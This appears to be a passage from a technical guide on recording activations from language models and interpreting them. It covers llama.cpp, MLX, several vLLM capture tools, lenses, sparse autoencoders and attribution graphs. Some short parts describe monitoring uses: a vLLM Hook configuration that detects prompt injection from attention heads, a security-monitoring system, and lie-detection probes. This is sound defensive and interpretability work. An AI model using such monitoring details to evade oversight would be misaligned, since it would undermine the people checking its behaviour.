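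Memory is the main obstacle for the user with a 12 GB card. According to candle-mi's documentation, models of up to about 7 billion parameters fit in 16 GB at 32-bit precision, but that can't be right, because 7 billion 4-byte numbers take 28 GB. At that precision, her card would hold fewer than 3 billion parameters. Smaller models run well. In the project's reported timings, a pass through a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 112 ms on a consumer graphics card and about 3 seconds on a CPU.

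candle-mi also has no KV cache. It recomputes the whole text for every new token, so generating 200 tokens after a 500-token prompt means processing 119,900 token positions instead of 699. The developers chose this so that a change to the activations can affect earlier positions again at every step. In their test, a steering method fixed two more rhymes out of fifteen without a cache and one more with it, which is too small a difference to settle anything. For reading activations, recomputing gains nothing, because later tokens don't affect earlier vectors.

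### MLX and mlux

On a Mac, the user can stay in Python and still read from a quantised model at full speed. MLX has no forward hooks like PyTorch's, but its models consist of ordinary Python objects, so a script can replace a layer with a wrapper that calls the original and keeps a copy of the output. mlux is a library built on this technique. The technique is also short enough to write by hand, here with mlx-lm, the standard package for running language models in MLX:

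```python
import mlx.core as mx
from mlx_lm import load

model, tok = load("mlx-community/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-4bit")
saved = []

class Recorder:
    def __init__(self, inner):
        self.inner = inner
    def __call__(self, *args, **kwargs):
        out = self.inner(*args, **kwargs)
        saved.append(out[0, -1])
        return out
    def __getattr__(self, name):
        return getattr(self.inner, name)

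layers = model.model.layers
layers[15] = Recorder(layers[15])
ids = tok.apply_chat_template(
    messages, add_generation_prompt=True, return_dict=False)
model(mx.array([ids]))
mx.save("question_001.npy", saved[0].astype(mx.float32))
```

The `__getattr__` lines pass on any other property that the model code looks up on the layer. Without them, some architectures fail with an error.

MLX evaluates lazily, computing a value only when something needs it. Calling the model only sets up the computation, which runs when `mx.save` writes out the values. Nothing here uses the logits, so MLX runs the first sixteen layers and skips the rest. A Mac's CPU and GPU also share memory, so no transfer between them slows the recording.

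MLX's lazy evaluation can use a lot of memory in long recordings, because each unevaluated entry in the list keeps the data needed to compute it. A script that collects thousands of vectors should evaluate them with `mx.eval` as it goes.

Wrappers depend on how mlx-lm lays out each model. The path to the layers differs in some architectures and can change with an update. This affects both mlux and the script above, so users should test either one on their own model and check the shape of one saved vector before planning a project around it.

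### Ollama and LM Studio

Ollama and LM Studio offer no documented way to read activations from inner layers. Their interfaces return text, reasoning, timings and token probabilities, and both have an embeddings endpoint that returns one vector for a whole text. Ollama now runs GGUF files through llama.cpp, which has the evaluation callback, but requests to Ollama can't reach it.

The practical workaround is to open the same file in llama.cpp. `ollama show --modelfile <model>` prints a `FROM` line with the path to the weights. The file's name is a long string of digits and letters with no `.gguf` ending, but llama.cpp can still open it with `-m`. If the output also has an `ADAPTER` line, the user has to load that file too, with `--lora`, or she will record activations from a different model than the one she chats with. Some older Ollama downloads have a layout that only Ollama can read, so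 for those she needs a GGUF file from another source. LM Studio keeps its models in a folder under their normal file names.

She also needs the exact prompt, which she can get from `lms log stream` in LM Studio or from her own script in Ollama's `raw` mode. She can then replay that prompt and the answer through her edited example program to get the activations for a conversation she had in either application.

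If the application was using MLX, there is no GGUF file to open. With LM Studio, she can pass the model's folder to `load` in the script above. A GGUF version of the same model would be rounded differently, so she would have to compare the two copies before using it.

| Engine or tool | What the user can read | How | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, `llama-debug` | a few values and the sum of any named tensor; full vectors from the end of the model | command-line options | command line |
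| llama.cpp, own callback | any named tensor in full | edit and compile an example program | basic C++ |
| llama.cpp server | token probabilities and embeddings | web requests | simple scripting |
| candle-mi | activations at named hook points, in small models | a Rust program | Rust |
| MLX, by hand or with mlux | the output of any module | a wrapper around the module | Python |
| Ollama | token probabilities and embeddings, no inner layers | open its GGUF file in llama.cpp | command line, then basic C++ |
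| LM Studio | token probabilities and embeddings, no inner layers | open its GGUF file in llama.cpp, or its MLX folder in Python | basic C++ or Python |

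## Reading activations in vLLM while it serves requests

Ten 200-token answers to each of a thousand questions total 2 million tokens. At 53 tokens a second, llama.cpp would take more than ten hours to generate them one after another. vLLM works on many requests at once, so it should finish much sooner, and with the right tool it can record activations as it generates. To run her 8-billion-parameter model in vLLM on a 12 GB card, the user needs a quantised version that vLLM can load. Its rounding probably differs from that of her GGUF file, so she has one more copy of the model to compare.

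### Matching rows to requests

vLLM batches the tokens of all active requests into one table, with a row for each token. Suppose request A contributes the last five tokens of its prompt, while B and C, which are already generating, contribute one token each. vLLM's metadata for that step contains the boundaries and the owners:

```
query_start_loc = [0, 5, 6, 7]
req_ids         = [A, B, C]
```

Rows 0 to 4 belong to A, row 5 to B and row 6 to C. The vector for the last token of A's prompt is in row 4. In the next step every request contributes one token, and A's new vector is in row 0. A hook that always takes the last row works for a single prompt in Transformers, but here it would return C's vector both times.

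vLLM can also split a long prompt over several steps, which is called chunked prefill. The last of A's rows is then the end of the prompt only in the final chunk. With prefix caching, the reused part of a prompt has no rows at all. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) presents a monitoring system for vLLM that avoids both problems by reading each prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes. A probe for guessing that runs before the answer starts needs only that vector.

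Getting the data off the GPU is harder. If the program waits for a copy to main memory at every layer, the GPU sits idle each time. Python hooks also don't fire when vLLM replays its CUDA graphs. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) explains that vLLM records these graphs at startup, before it accepts any requests. A tool's copying code must therefore be installed before the recording to be part of the graph. Otherwise, the tool has to run without graphs or use a route that already carries activations out of the model.

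### vLLM's own extraction

vLLM has had such a route since version 0.18.0. Its developers needed recordings to train draft models, the small models that propose tokens in speculative decoding. Some draft models take the main model's hidden states as input (here, the residual stream between layers). Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes how the feature reuses existing parts of the engine:

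1. vLLM passes the residual stream from the chosen layers to a draft model, as it would in speculative decoding.
2. The draft model is a dummy. Its attention layer does no attention and only writes the vectors into a KV cache of its own.
3. A connector, the component that normally moves KV caches between machines, saves the contents of that cache to a file.

The engine tracks the activation vectors the same way it tracks keys and values, so it needs no extra bookkeeping. The design also supports prefix caching, so a reused prompt should still come with its vectors, which a hook would miss.

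This command starts a server that saves two layers of a Qwen model:

```
vllm serve Qwen/Qwen3-8B --no-enable-chunked-prefill \
  --kv_transfer_config '{
    "kv_connector_extra_config": {"shared_storage_path": "/dev/shm/vectors"},
    "kv_role": "kv_producer",
    "kv_connector": "ExampleHiddenStatesConnector"}' \
  --speculative_config '{
    "draft_model_config":
      {"hf_config": {"eagle_aux_hidden_state_layer_ids": [18, 36]}},
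    "num_speculative_tokens": 1,
    "method": "extract_hidden_states"}'
```

The model has 36 layers, and 36 selects the output of the last one, so 18 should give the vector after the eighteenth layer, `hidden_states[18]` in Transformers. The last layer's output won't match between the two programs, because vLLM saves it without the final normalisation. Each response includes the path of a file with the vectors and the token IDs, and the user can decode the IDs to check the chat template.

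At first, vLLM saved vectors for prompt tokens only and held up other work while it wrote them. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, background threads now do the writing, and a request can set `include_output_tokens` to true to get vectors for the answer as well. The option is off by default. According to the same documentation, users must disable chunked prefill, although Schmitt-Ulms listed it among the features the design supports. Without chunked prefill, a whole prompt has to fit into one step.

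The saved vectors take up GPU memory that the conversation could otherwise use. In a model of the user's size, saving vectors from four layers adds 32 KB per token to the 128 KB for keys and values, so the card holds about a fifth less text. Schmitt-Ulms gives a file size of 268 MB for a text of 8,000 tokens with four layers. Files in `/dev/shm` use main memory, so a script should delete each one after reading it. vLLM lets clients choose their own file paths only if the server's owner allows it, because a client could otherwise write anywhere on the machine.

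### vLLM Hook

vLLM's extraction provides only the vectors between layers. IBM's plug-in vLLM Hook also reads attention, and it can steer. Users describe what they want in a configuration file that names the model, the layers or attention heads, and the token positions. A worker inside vLLM captures or changes the values, and an optional analyzer turns captured values into a score. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, list three workers, one for hidden states, one for queries and keys, and one for steering.

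The sample file is for detecting prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions meant to divert the model from its task. It lists 41 attention heads in layers 6 to 19 of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model and specifies saving the query only for the last token. Fused attention kernels don't store attention scores, so the analyzer recomputes them from the saved queries and keys. For a 1,000-token prompt, it computes 41,000 scores, compared with 41 million in the full tables for the same heads.

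Someone first has to find out which heads matter, and vLLM Hook doesn't help with that. Ko and colleagues expect users to do this outside vLLM, for instance in Transformers, and then share the configuration files.

Version 0 of vLLM.hook used ordinary PyTorch hooks. Version 1, from November 2026, sets aside a fixed buffer for each layer and by default includes the copying of activations in the CUDA graphs. It requires vLLM's newer core, described in vLLM's *Model Runner V2*, so older installations have to stay on version 0. IBM's *vLLM.hook* documents three ways to get the values back: with the response, through shared memory or in files on disk. Mac users may be able to use the tool too, since Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, list a contribution that supports Apple chips through the Metal version of vLLM. That contribution predates version 1, so it may not work with the new capture method.

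### vLLM-Lens

vLLM-Lens comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which also publishes Inspect. It reads and changes only the residual stream, but each request can have its own settings. In one batch, A can return the vectors from layer 15, B can receive a steering vector, and C can run untouched.

*vLLM-lens* works in three stages, according to its package page. When a request arrives, the plug-in removes the extra settings from it and attaches PyTorch hooks if none are in place. During the forward pass, each hook uses `query_start_loc` and `req_ids` to find the rows of the request whose activations are to be captured, then losslessly compresses them and moves them to main memory. When the answer is complete, the plug-in drops any surplus rows, which occur because vLLM's scheduler often runs a little past the end of an answer. It then returns the vectors with the text.

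The user can call it from Inspect by putting `vllm-lens/` in front of the model's name:

```python
config = GenerateConfig(
    temperature=0.0, max_tokens=1,
    extra_body={"extra_args": {"output_residual_stream": [15]}})
output = await model.generate(messages, config=config)
vectors = output.metadata["activations"]["residual_stream"]
```

She can then save an activation and a score for every question in the same run when she repeats her tests. She should compare one vector with her Transformers copy, since 15 could mean the layer with index 15 or the vector after fifteen layers.

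### DMI-Lib

DMI-Lib, the tool by Yu and colleagues, can read nearly everything the model computes outside the fused attention kernel. They designed it to keep the copying away from the computation as far as possible:

1. At each chosen point, an extra GPU operation copies the tensor into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the tool fills in a circle. The data doesn't leave the GPU yet, so this is fast.
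2. The operation then writes a short note of where the data is and how long it is.
3. A thread on the CPU watches for these notes, collects several, and copies the data to main memory while the GPU continues.
4. Other threads match each block with a list of requests and token ranges, cut it up by request, and store it in a database.

The tool can prepare that list before each pass because vLLM has already decided which requests to process. The copying operation doesn't depend on Python, so it can be part of a CUDA graph.

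If the model produces data faster than the connection to main memory can carry it, the ring fills. By default, DMI-Lib then makes the model wait, so the recording stays complete. In its other mode, DMI-Lib drops some requests from the recording and lets the model continue.

ProjectDMX's *DMI* calls the software a research preview and lists support for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and the GPT-2 family. Its vLLM sample sets `dmx_null_mode` to true, which captures everything and then discards it. Anyone who copies the sample has to change that setting and configure a database to keep any data.

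A capture inside a CUDA graph can also fail without an error message, because vLLM may reuse a version of the model compiled before the user added the capture. The system in *Language Model Security Modules* guards against this by including its capture settings in the label vLLM uses to find a compiled model. If the capture doesn't run, the system rejects the request. A home user can check a capture by comparing the number of saved vectors with the number of tokens. A complete recording may have one fewer vector than tokens, because the model never processes the last token it produces.

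| Tool | What it reads | Can it steer? | How the data leaves the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's extraction | residual stream between layers | no | through a KV cache into files |
| vLLM Hook 1 | hidden states, queries and keys | yes | through fixed buffers in the CUDA graphs |
| vLLM-Lens | residual stream | yes | through PyTorch hooks into main memory |
| DMI-Lib | most inputs and outputs inside each layer | not yet | through a ring buffer, in the background |

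### Speed

The people who built these tools also ran the benchmarks, and several of the versions they compared have changed since.

The developers of vLLM-Lens generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, an older model from Meta, and recorded one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers with hooks, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM version at the time, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without any recording. Plain vLLM was therefore about ten times as fast as Transformers on this job, so the choice of engine explains nearly all of the gap between vLLM-Lens and Transformers. The gap would be smaller for someone who sends one prompt at a time, because much of vLLM's advantage comes from batching. The developers had also tuned vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the test. In a provisional trial, an unreleased version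 of nnsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four.

Yu and colleagues ran their main comparison in Transformers, on an H100 server card with 500 chat requests. They placed seven hooks in every layer, 224 in total for Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the overhead against the same engine without recording:

| Method | Overhead | Average |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 0.4% to 6.8% | 3.6% |
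| PyTorch hooks | 34.0% to 59.8% | 46.9% |
| nnsight | 54.1% to 71.2% | 62.3% |

In a separate test on a small Qwen model, replacing DMI-Lib's ring buffer with ordinary Python callbacks raised the overhead of a decode step from 5% to 64%. Almost all of that 64% came from slower computation, and only about a twentieth from moving data. This is better evidence for the design than the comparison with other tools, because only one part changed. It also suggests that interrupting the engine adds more overhead than moving a moderate amount of data.

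DMI-Lib also slows down badly when it records too much data. Yu and colleagues tested it with prompts only, since prefill produces activations fastest, and switched on all 325 hooks, including those for full attention tables. This added 575% to 726% overhead, so the job took about seven to eight times as long. PyTorch hooks added 807%. A larger ring only delayed the slowdown. When DMI-Lib left some requests out of the recording, the overhead fell from 692% to 56%.

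They also tested vLLM Hook, which slowed responses severely. On vLLM 0.17.0, they recorded the hidden states of every layer while requests arrived at random times. At one request a second, recording with vLLM Hook raised the median time to first token from 12–34 ms to 152–252 ms, and each later token took five to eight times as long. By comparison, DMI-Lib raised the time per token for Llama-3.1-8B from 7.0 to 7.3 ms.

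IBM's own figures are very different. In Ko and Chen's test of the prompt-injection check on a Granite model, a run took 1.060 seconds without the check, 1.072 with vLLM Hook and 1.153 with a second model call instead. In their steering test, a small Phi-3 model took about 2.7 seconds in vLLM with or without steering, and 25.1 seconds with steering in Transformers. Most of the difference between the two steered runs again comes from the engine.

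The two sets of results can both be right. The prompt-injection check needs only one token's query from each selected head, while Yu and colleagues copied every layer for every token and made the engine wait each time. They also tested version 0, whose hooks prevented CUDA graph replay. Version 1 removes that cause of slowdown, and Ko and colleagues claim it adds only a small overhead during decoding, but they give no benchmark. The old result is a reason to avoid version 0 for heavy recording, but it is little evidence about version 1, which still needs independent testing.

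vLLM's own extraction has two rival assessments. IBM reports that vLLM Hook produces numerically equivalent hidden states and leaves more memory for the KV cache. When only the last token matters, its delay also doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. ProjectDMX compared DMI-Lib with vLLM's extraction on Qwen3-4B and reports 13 times as much data per token, with an overhead 15 to 17 times lower at batch sizes of 16 and 32. In ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, the same comparison has 37 tensors on vLLM's side and about 438 captures per pass on DMI-Lib's. That page still describes vLLM's extraction as limited to prompt tokens, so the test may also predate the background writing. And a user who wants one layer for a probe has no use for the other 437 captures.

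She can measure how the tool affects running time on her own machine in a few minutes. She can run two hundred of her questions with and without the tool, at a temperature of zero and with the same number of requests in progress, and take the ratio of the two times. If she saves the answers, she can also check whether the tool changed any text.

### Which hooks change the output

The test by Yu and colleagues on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM shows, position by position, where a hook changes the output:

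| Values the hook copies | Output at 16 bits | Output at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| token IDs | identical | identical |
| residual stream, normalised layer inputs | identical | identical |
| queries and keys | slightly different | identical |
| values, output of attention | identical | identical |
| input, inner values and output of the MLP | identical | identical |
| final vector and logits | identical | identical |
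| attention scores and patterns | not readable | not readable |

Most probes read the residual stream, which the table lists as safe. The result for queries and keys may depend on the model, because Qwen3 normalises them before encoding the token's position and Llama models don't.

The table covers hooks that are part of the CUDA graph. A tool that switches off vLLM's compilation changes which operations run together throughout the model, which can alter the rounding even where the hook itself does not. On a busy server, other people's requests also change the batch size from step to step, and Khatri found that this shifts the activations slightly. Two recordings of the same prompt will therefore rarely match exactly.

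### Attention scores

vLLM Hook gets around the missing attention scores by recomputing a few of them. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, instead modify the fused kernel so that it exports the large scores and discards the rest. A fused kernel processes the keys in blocks, and for each query it keeps a running sum of the exponentiated scores. If $S_c$ is the score of key $c$, its share of the attention after the blocks seen so far is

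$$\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{k\ \text{seen}} e^{S_k}}$$

The sum in the denominator grows with every block, so a key's share can only fall. If the share is below a threshold when the kernel first computes it, the final share will be too, so the kernel can discard it. The kernel keeps the others as candidates and checks them again after the last block. Because the shares add up to 1, a threshold of 1% leaves at most 100 keys per query, compared with 8,000 entries in the full row for the last query of an 8,000-token text.

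OrigaMI is a research prototype that builds this kernel and other reading and steering operations into vLLM's CUDA graphs. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods to decide what OrigaMI should support. Some need attention scores, but most read or change the vector after the MLP, which all four tools in the comparison above can reach or reconstruct.

### Models spread over several GPUs

A model too large for one GPU usually runs with tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. Queries, keys and the inner values of the MLP are split across the GPUs. The GPUs add up their partial results at the end of each attention module and each MLP, so every GPU has the full residual stream. vLLM-Lens saves the residual stream from the first GPU only, but applies steering on all of them to keep the copies identical. DMI-Lib records whatever each GPU holds, labels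 it with the GPU's number, and leaves the pieces to be joined later. On four GPUs, DMI-Lib added at most 3.3% to the running time of a 14-billion-parameter model in Transformers.

The vLLM-Lens developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations. This took just under two minutes with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two GPUs, and four and a half minutes with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on four machines with four GPUs each.

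*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system for a smaller budget, which runs on four workstation cards with 48 GB each. It uses DeepSpeed, another inference library, and records every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model while the model generates about 20 tokens a second. The system saves only the newest token's vectors at each step and analyses them after generation has finished. For 1,500 tokens, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector, each type of activation takes up a manageable 2 GB.

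The paper's headline speedup of 41 times is for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with the paper's own version of an older tool that reruns the model for each layer. It is weak evidence of how much overhead recording adds. The paper also looks unfinished. One caption contains a reminder to replace dummy values with measurements, the time given for 1,500 tokens is 75 seconds in one place and 61 in another, and the steering results include layers 35 and 62 of a model that has 32 layers. The method is plausible, but the figures need confirmation.

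*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the largest recording, which saved one layer's activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens. Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang because they expected it to need fewer changes than vLLM. Like DMI-Lib, their code copies each tensor to a buffer on the GPU and lets a separate thread move it to main memory. A machine with eight GPUs recorded 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines needed about six hours. The compressed result took up 33 TB, or 11 KB per token.

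Goodfire simplified the job by recording activations from finished texts. The engine only had to run prefill, the faster phase, and the engineers could leave out support for CUDA graphs, which mainly help with decoding. They also read the residual stream right after the GPUs summed their results, so they didn't have to assemble each vector from pieces.

Recording activations from finished texts works just as well on one card. The user can generate her 2 million tokens at full speed with no recording tool attached, then send each question and answer back to vLLM as a prompt, with extraction on and a limit of one new token. The activations from one layer for all the answers take about 16 GB on disk.

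## Translating activations into words

The 16 GB recording holds 2 million vectors, and several tools can turn such a vector into words. The simplest reuses the model's own output matrix and takes a few lines of Python. The most demanding uses a second language model trained to describe the first one's activations. All of them return words for any vector, even a random one, so a plausible result proves little until the user has tested it.

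### The logit lens

To score the possible next tokens, the model normalises its final vector and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$. The logit lens does the same to the vector from an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell))$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if all the layers after $\ell$ added nothing. In the Transformers script that produced `out`, these lines print the top five tokens at every fourth layer:

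```python
with torch.no_grad():
    for i in range(4, 32, 4):
        h = out.hidden_states[i][0, -1]
        logits = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(h))
        print(i, [tok.decode(t) for t in logits.topk(5).indices])
```

The loop leaves out the last entry of `hidden_states`, which Transformers has already normalised.

*J-Space* (2026) gives an example using Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the lens's top tokens are loose continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The model had to identify the animal before it could give the number of legs, and the lens reveals that step even though the model doesn't write it out.

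For the composer question, the first token of the answer is probably "He" or "The", so the user should append "He studied in" to the prompt and read the vector at "in". If "Vienna" ranks first in the last few layers, she learns nothing she couldn't get from the token probabilities. It would be more interesting if the correct city ranked first at layer 24 but had lost that rank by layer 31, because the final probabilities wouldn't show this.

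The lens is least reliable in the early layers, because the output matrix fits the vectors of the last layer and the direction for a concept can shift between layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the readouts favour certain tokens regardless of the input, and that the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. When it fails, the softmax still ranks some token first, so the user sees an odd word rather than an error message.

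### Tuned lens and Jacobian lens

The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training chooses the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This corrects the mismatch between layers, but it can also hide intermediate steps. If "spider" in the middle of the model usually leads to "eight" at the end, the translation can learn to output "eight" before the model has computed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the plain logit lens does.

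In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measure how a small change to a vector at layer $\ell$ changes the final vector, both at the same token and at later ones. For one prompt, this gives a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. They average it over token positions and 1,000 ordinary texts:

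$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The top tokens are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce now or later, averaged over many contexts. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. On the spider prompt in *J-Space*, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, several layers before it appears in the logit lens.

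Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Each token has a direction in the J-lens, so Gurnee and colleagues could exchange the "spider" part of a vector for an equal amount of "ant" and leave the rest alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and they swapped in a different one. The new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. Exchanging France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across a larger set of such tests, however, the swaps produced the matching answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

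Those experiments used Anthropic's closed models. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes a partial replication on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. On some prompts, swapping the intermediate step (France) and swapping the final answer (Paris) worked about equally well. This result could also be explained more simply if both words share a general "French" direction and the model never takes two separate steps. The reviewer finds the overall evidence convincing but expects the lens to produce false positives and miss some concepts.

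If a word is missing from the J-lens readout, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent. The lens has one direction per token, so it has no single entry for an idea whose name takes several tokens. The few directions active at once account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, and the lens does not capture the rest. The readout is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it just shows the token about to come next. In Sonnet 4.5 the useful range was 38% to 92% of the depth, which in a 32-layer model would be about layers 12 to 29.

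Fitting a lens is slow because the work grows with both the number of parameters and the width of the residual stream. *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis, measured 22.4 seconds per prompt for the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 medium on an L4, a small server card, or more than six hours for 1,000 prompts. By the same scaling, 1,000 prompts would take over three weeks on that card for an 8-billion-parameter model. Fewer prompts can be enough for a rough lens. The *jspace-lenses* developer fitted a 1.3-billion-parameter model overnight on a laptop with 40 prompts.

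Most users can download a lens instead. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers fitted files for 36 open models, up to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For a model of the user's size, the file holds one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix per layer and takes up about 1 GB at 16 bits. Among newer variants, the J++-lens in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster, while *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* pairs standard lenses with a version that computes the derivatives differently. The user would do well to start with the standard lens, which more people have tested.

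### Feature dictionaries

A lens can only output tokens. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of directions from a large collection of activations, so it can also pick up patterns with no one-word name, such as the end of a quotation. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, give the form that Google's Gemma Scope uses. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a longer list of feature values $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

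$$f = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every value at or below its threshold $\theta$ to zero. If the encoder computes 12.3, 0.8 and −2.1 for three features with thresholds of 1, their values become 12.3, 0 and 0. The decoder then adds 12.3 times the first feature's direction and nothing for the others. A typical dictionary might have 32,768 features, with a few dozen active on any one token.

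Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise them. Older versions penalise the sum of their values instead of the count, and some newer ones fix the number of active features. The loss doesn't reward features for having a meaning that a person can name, so people or language models have to label them afterwards.

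Training a good dictionary takes billions of tokens, so the choice of model often depends on which dictionaries are available. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, cover every layer of five Gemma 3 sizes. Neuronpedia, an open-source site for browsing model internals, listed these and other sets in October 2026:

| Model | Dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind |
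| Gemma 4 | a set by David Chanin |
| Qwen | Qwen Scope, from Alibaba, and independent sets for Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope, from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team, and a set from EleutherAI |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | a set from Goodfire |
| gpt-oss | a set by Andy Arditi |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | sets by David Chanin and Bartosz Cywinski |

The Python library SAELens loads many of them. This script encodes the vector that the user saved earlier from `hidden_states[16]`:

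```python
import torch
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="llama_scope_lxr_8x", sae_id="l15r_8x")
h = torch.load("question_001.pt")[None].to(sae.dtype)
with torch.no_grad():
    f = sae.encode(h)
    print(f[0].topk(10))
    print((h - sae.decode(f)).norm() / h.norm())
```

The first printout lists the ten strongest features and their numbers. The second gives the reconstruction error as a share of the vector's length. Llama Scope was trained on the base model, but the user has the instruction-tuned one, so she should compare this error with the error on plain text in the base model. A much larger error means the dictionary fits her activations poorly. Quantisation can worsen the fit, as it did in Duan's test.

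To find out what feature 8,234 stands for, she picks the model and dictionary on Neuronpedia and enters the number. The feature's page shows the passages on which it was most active, the tokens it makes more likely, and how often it fires, and has a box for trying new text. She can also search more than 50 million features by label, or submit a sentence and see which features it activates. Anything she types there goes to Neuronpedia's servers. For private conversations, she can download the site's bulk label exports and look up the numbers offline, or run the open-source site on her own machine.

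The labels are the weakest part, because a language model usually writes them after seeing a feature's top passages and can settle on a pattern that isn't there. *Quote* forced tokens into a Llama model's output, and one feature, labeled as being about an invasive species, kept activating on those tokens. It looked as if the model had noticed the intrusion, but the feature's passages were mostly grammatical fragments and special characters. *Quote* also had Claude interpret the features automatically, and Claude took the label at face value.

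A user can test a label by writing 20 sentences that should activate the feature and 20 similar ones that shouldn't. Even an accurate label can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues list several known faults, including features that never fire, duplicates, and absorption, where a narrow feature takes over some cases that a broad one should cover. A feature for cities might not fire on "Vienna" because a separate Vienna feature fires instead. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds also contain partly different features.

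A researcher could look for a "guessing" feature by comparing questions the model gets right with those it gets wrong, but she would then have to test any candidate on different questions. With 32,768 features and a 1% significance level, up to about 330 would pass the first comparison by chance.

### Attribution graphs

A feature list doesn't show which features caused which. circuit-tracer, an open-source library, estimates those links for one prompt and draws them as a graph. It relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but take an MLP's input and predict its output. The library replaces the MLPs with transcoders and holds the attention patterns and normalisation at the values they had for this prompt. The remaining path from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then linear, and the strength of the link is

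$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \, (w_t^{\mathrm{enc}})^\top M \, w_s^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $f_s$ is the value of the first feature, $w_s^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it writes, $w_t^{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction the second feature reads, and $M$ is the fixed linear path between them. The library keeps only the strongest links. In the standard example, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path runs from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin.

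Small models need only moderate hardware. Gemma-2-2B takes about 5 GB at 16 bits. Transcoders with 16,384 features for each of its 26 layers take about 4 GB more, and the library needs additional memory to compute the links. The user's 12 GB card could just hold all this if she moved some of the data to main memory. She could also run small models on Google Colab, which rents out graphics cards through the browser, or make graphs on Neuronpedia's website without writing code. According to Neuronpedia, circuit-tracer has accepted any Transformers model through nnsight since version 0.3.1, once the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. She would still need transcoders for that model, and an 8-billion-parameter model with its transcoders wouldn't fit on her card.

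A graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the real one. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears as unlabeled error nodes. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to "Dallas". Before relying on a path, a user should switch off the feature in the middle of it in the original model and check that the answer changes. Graphs are most useful for studying one puzzling answer in depth, but a user comparing a thousand questions needs something quicker to read.

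### Models that describe activations

Language models can also translate activations into sentences. The simplest version, Patchscopes, needs no training. The user gives the model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation vector at the question mark with a recorded one. The model continues the pattern, ideally by naming what the recorded vector contains. But models aren't trained on activations inserted this way, and the output can omit or distort what the vector contained.

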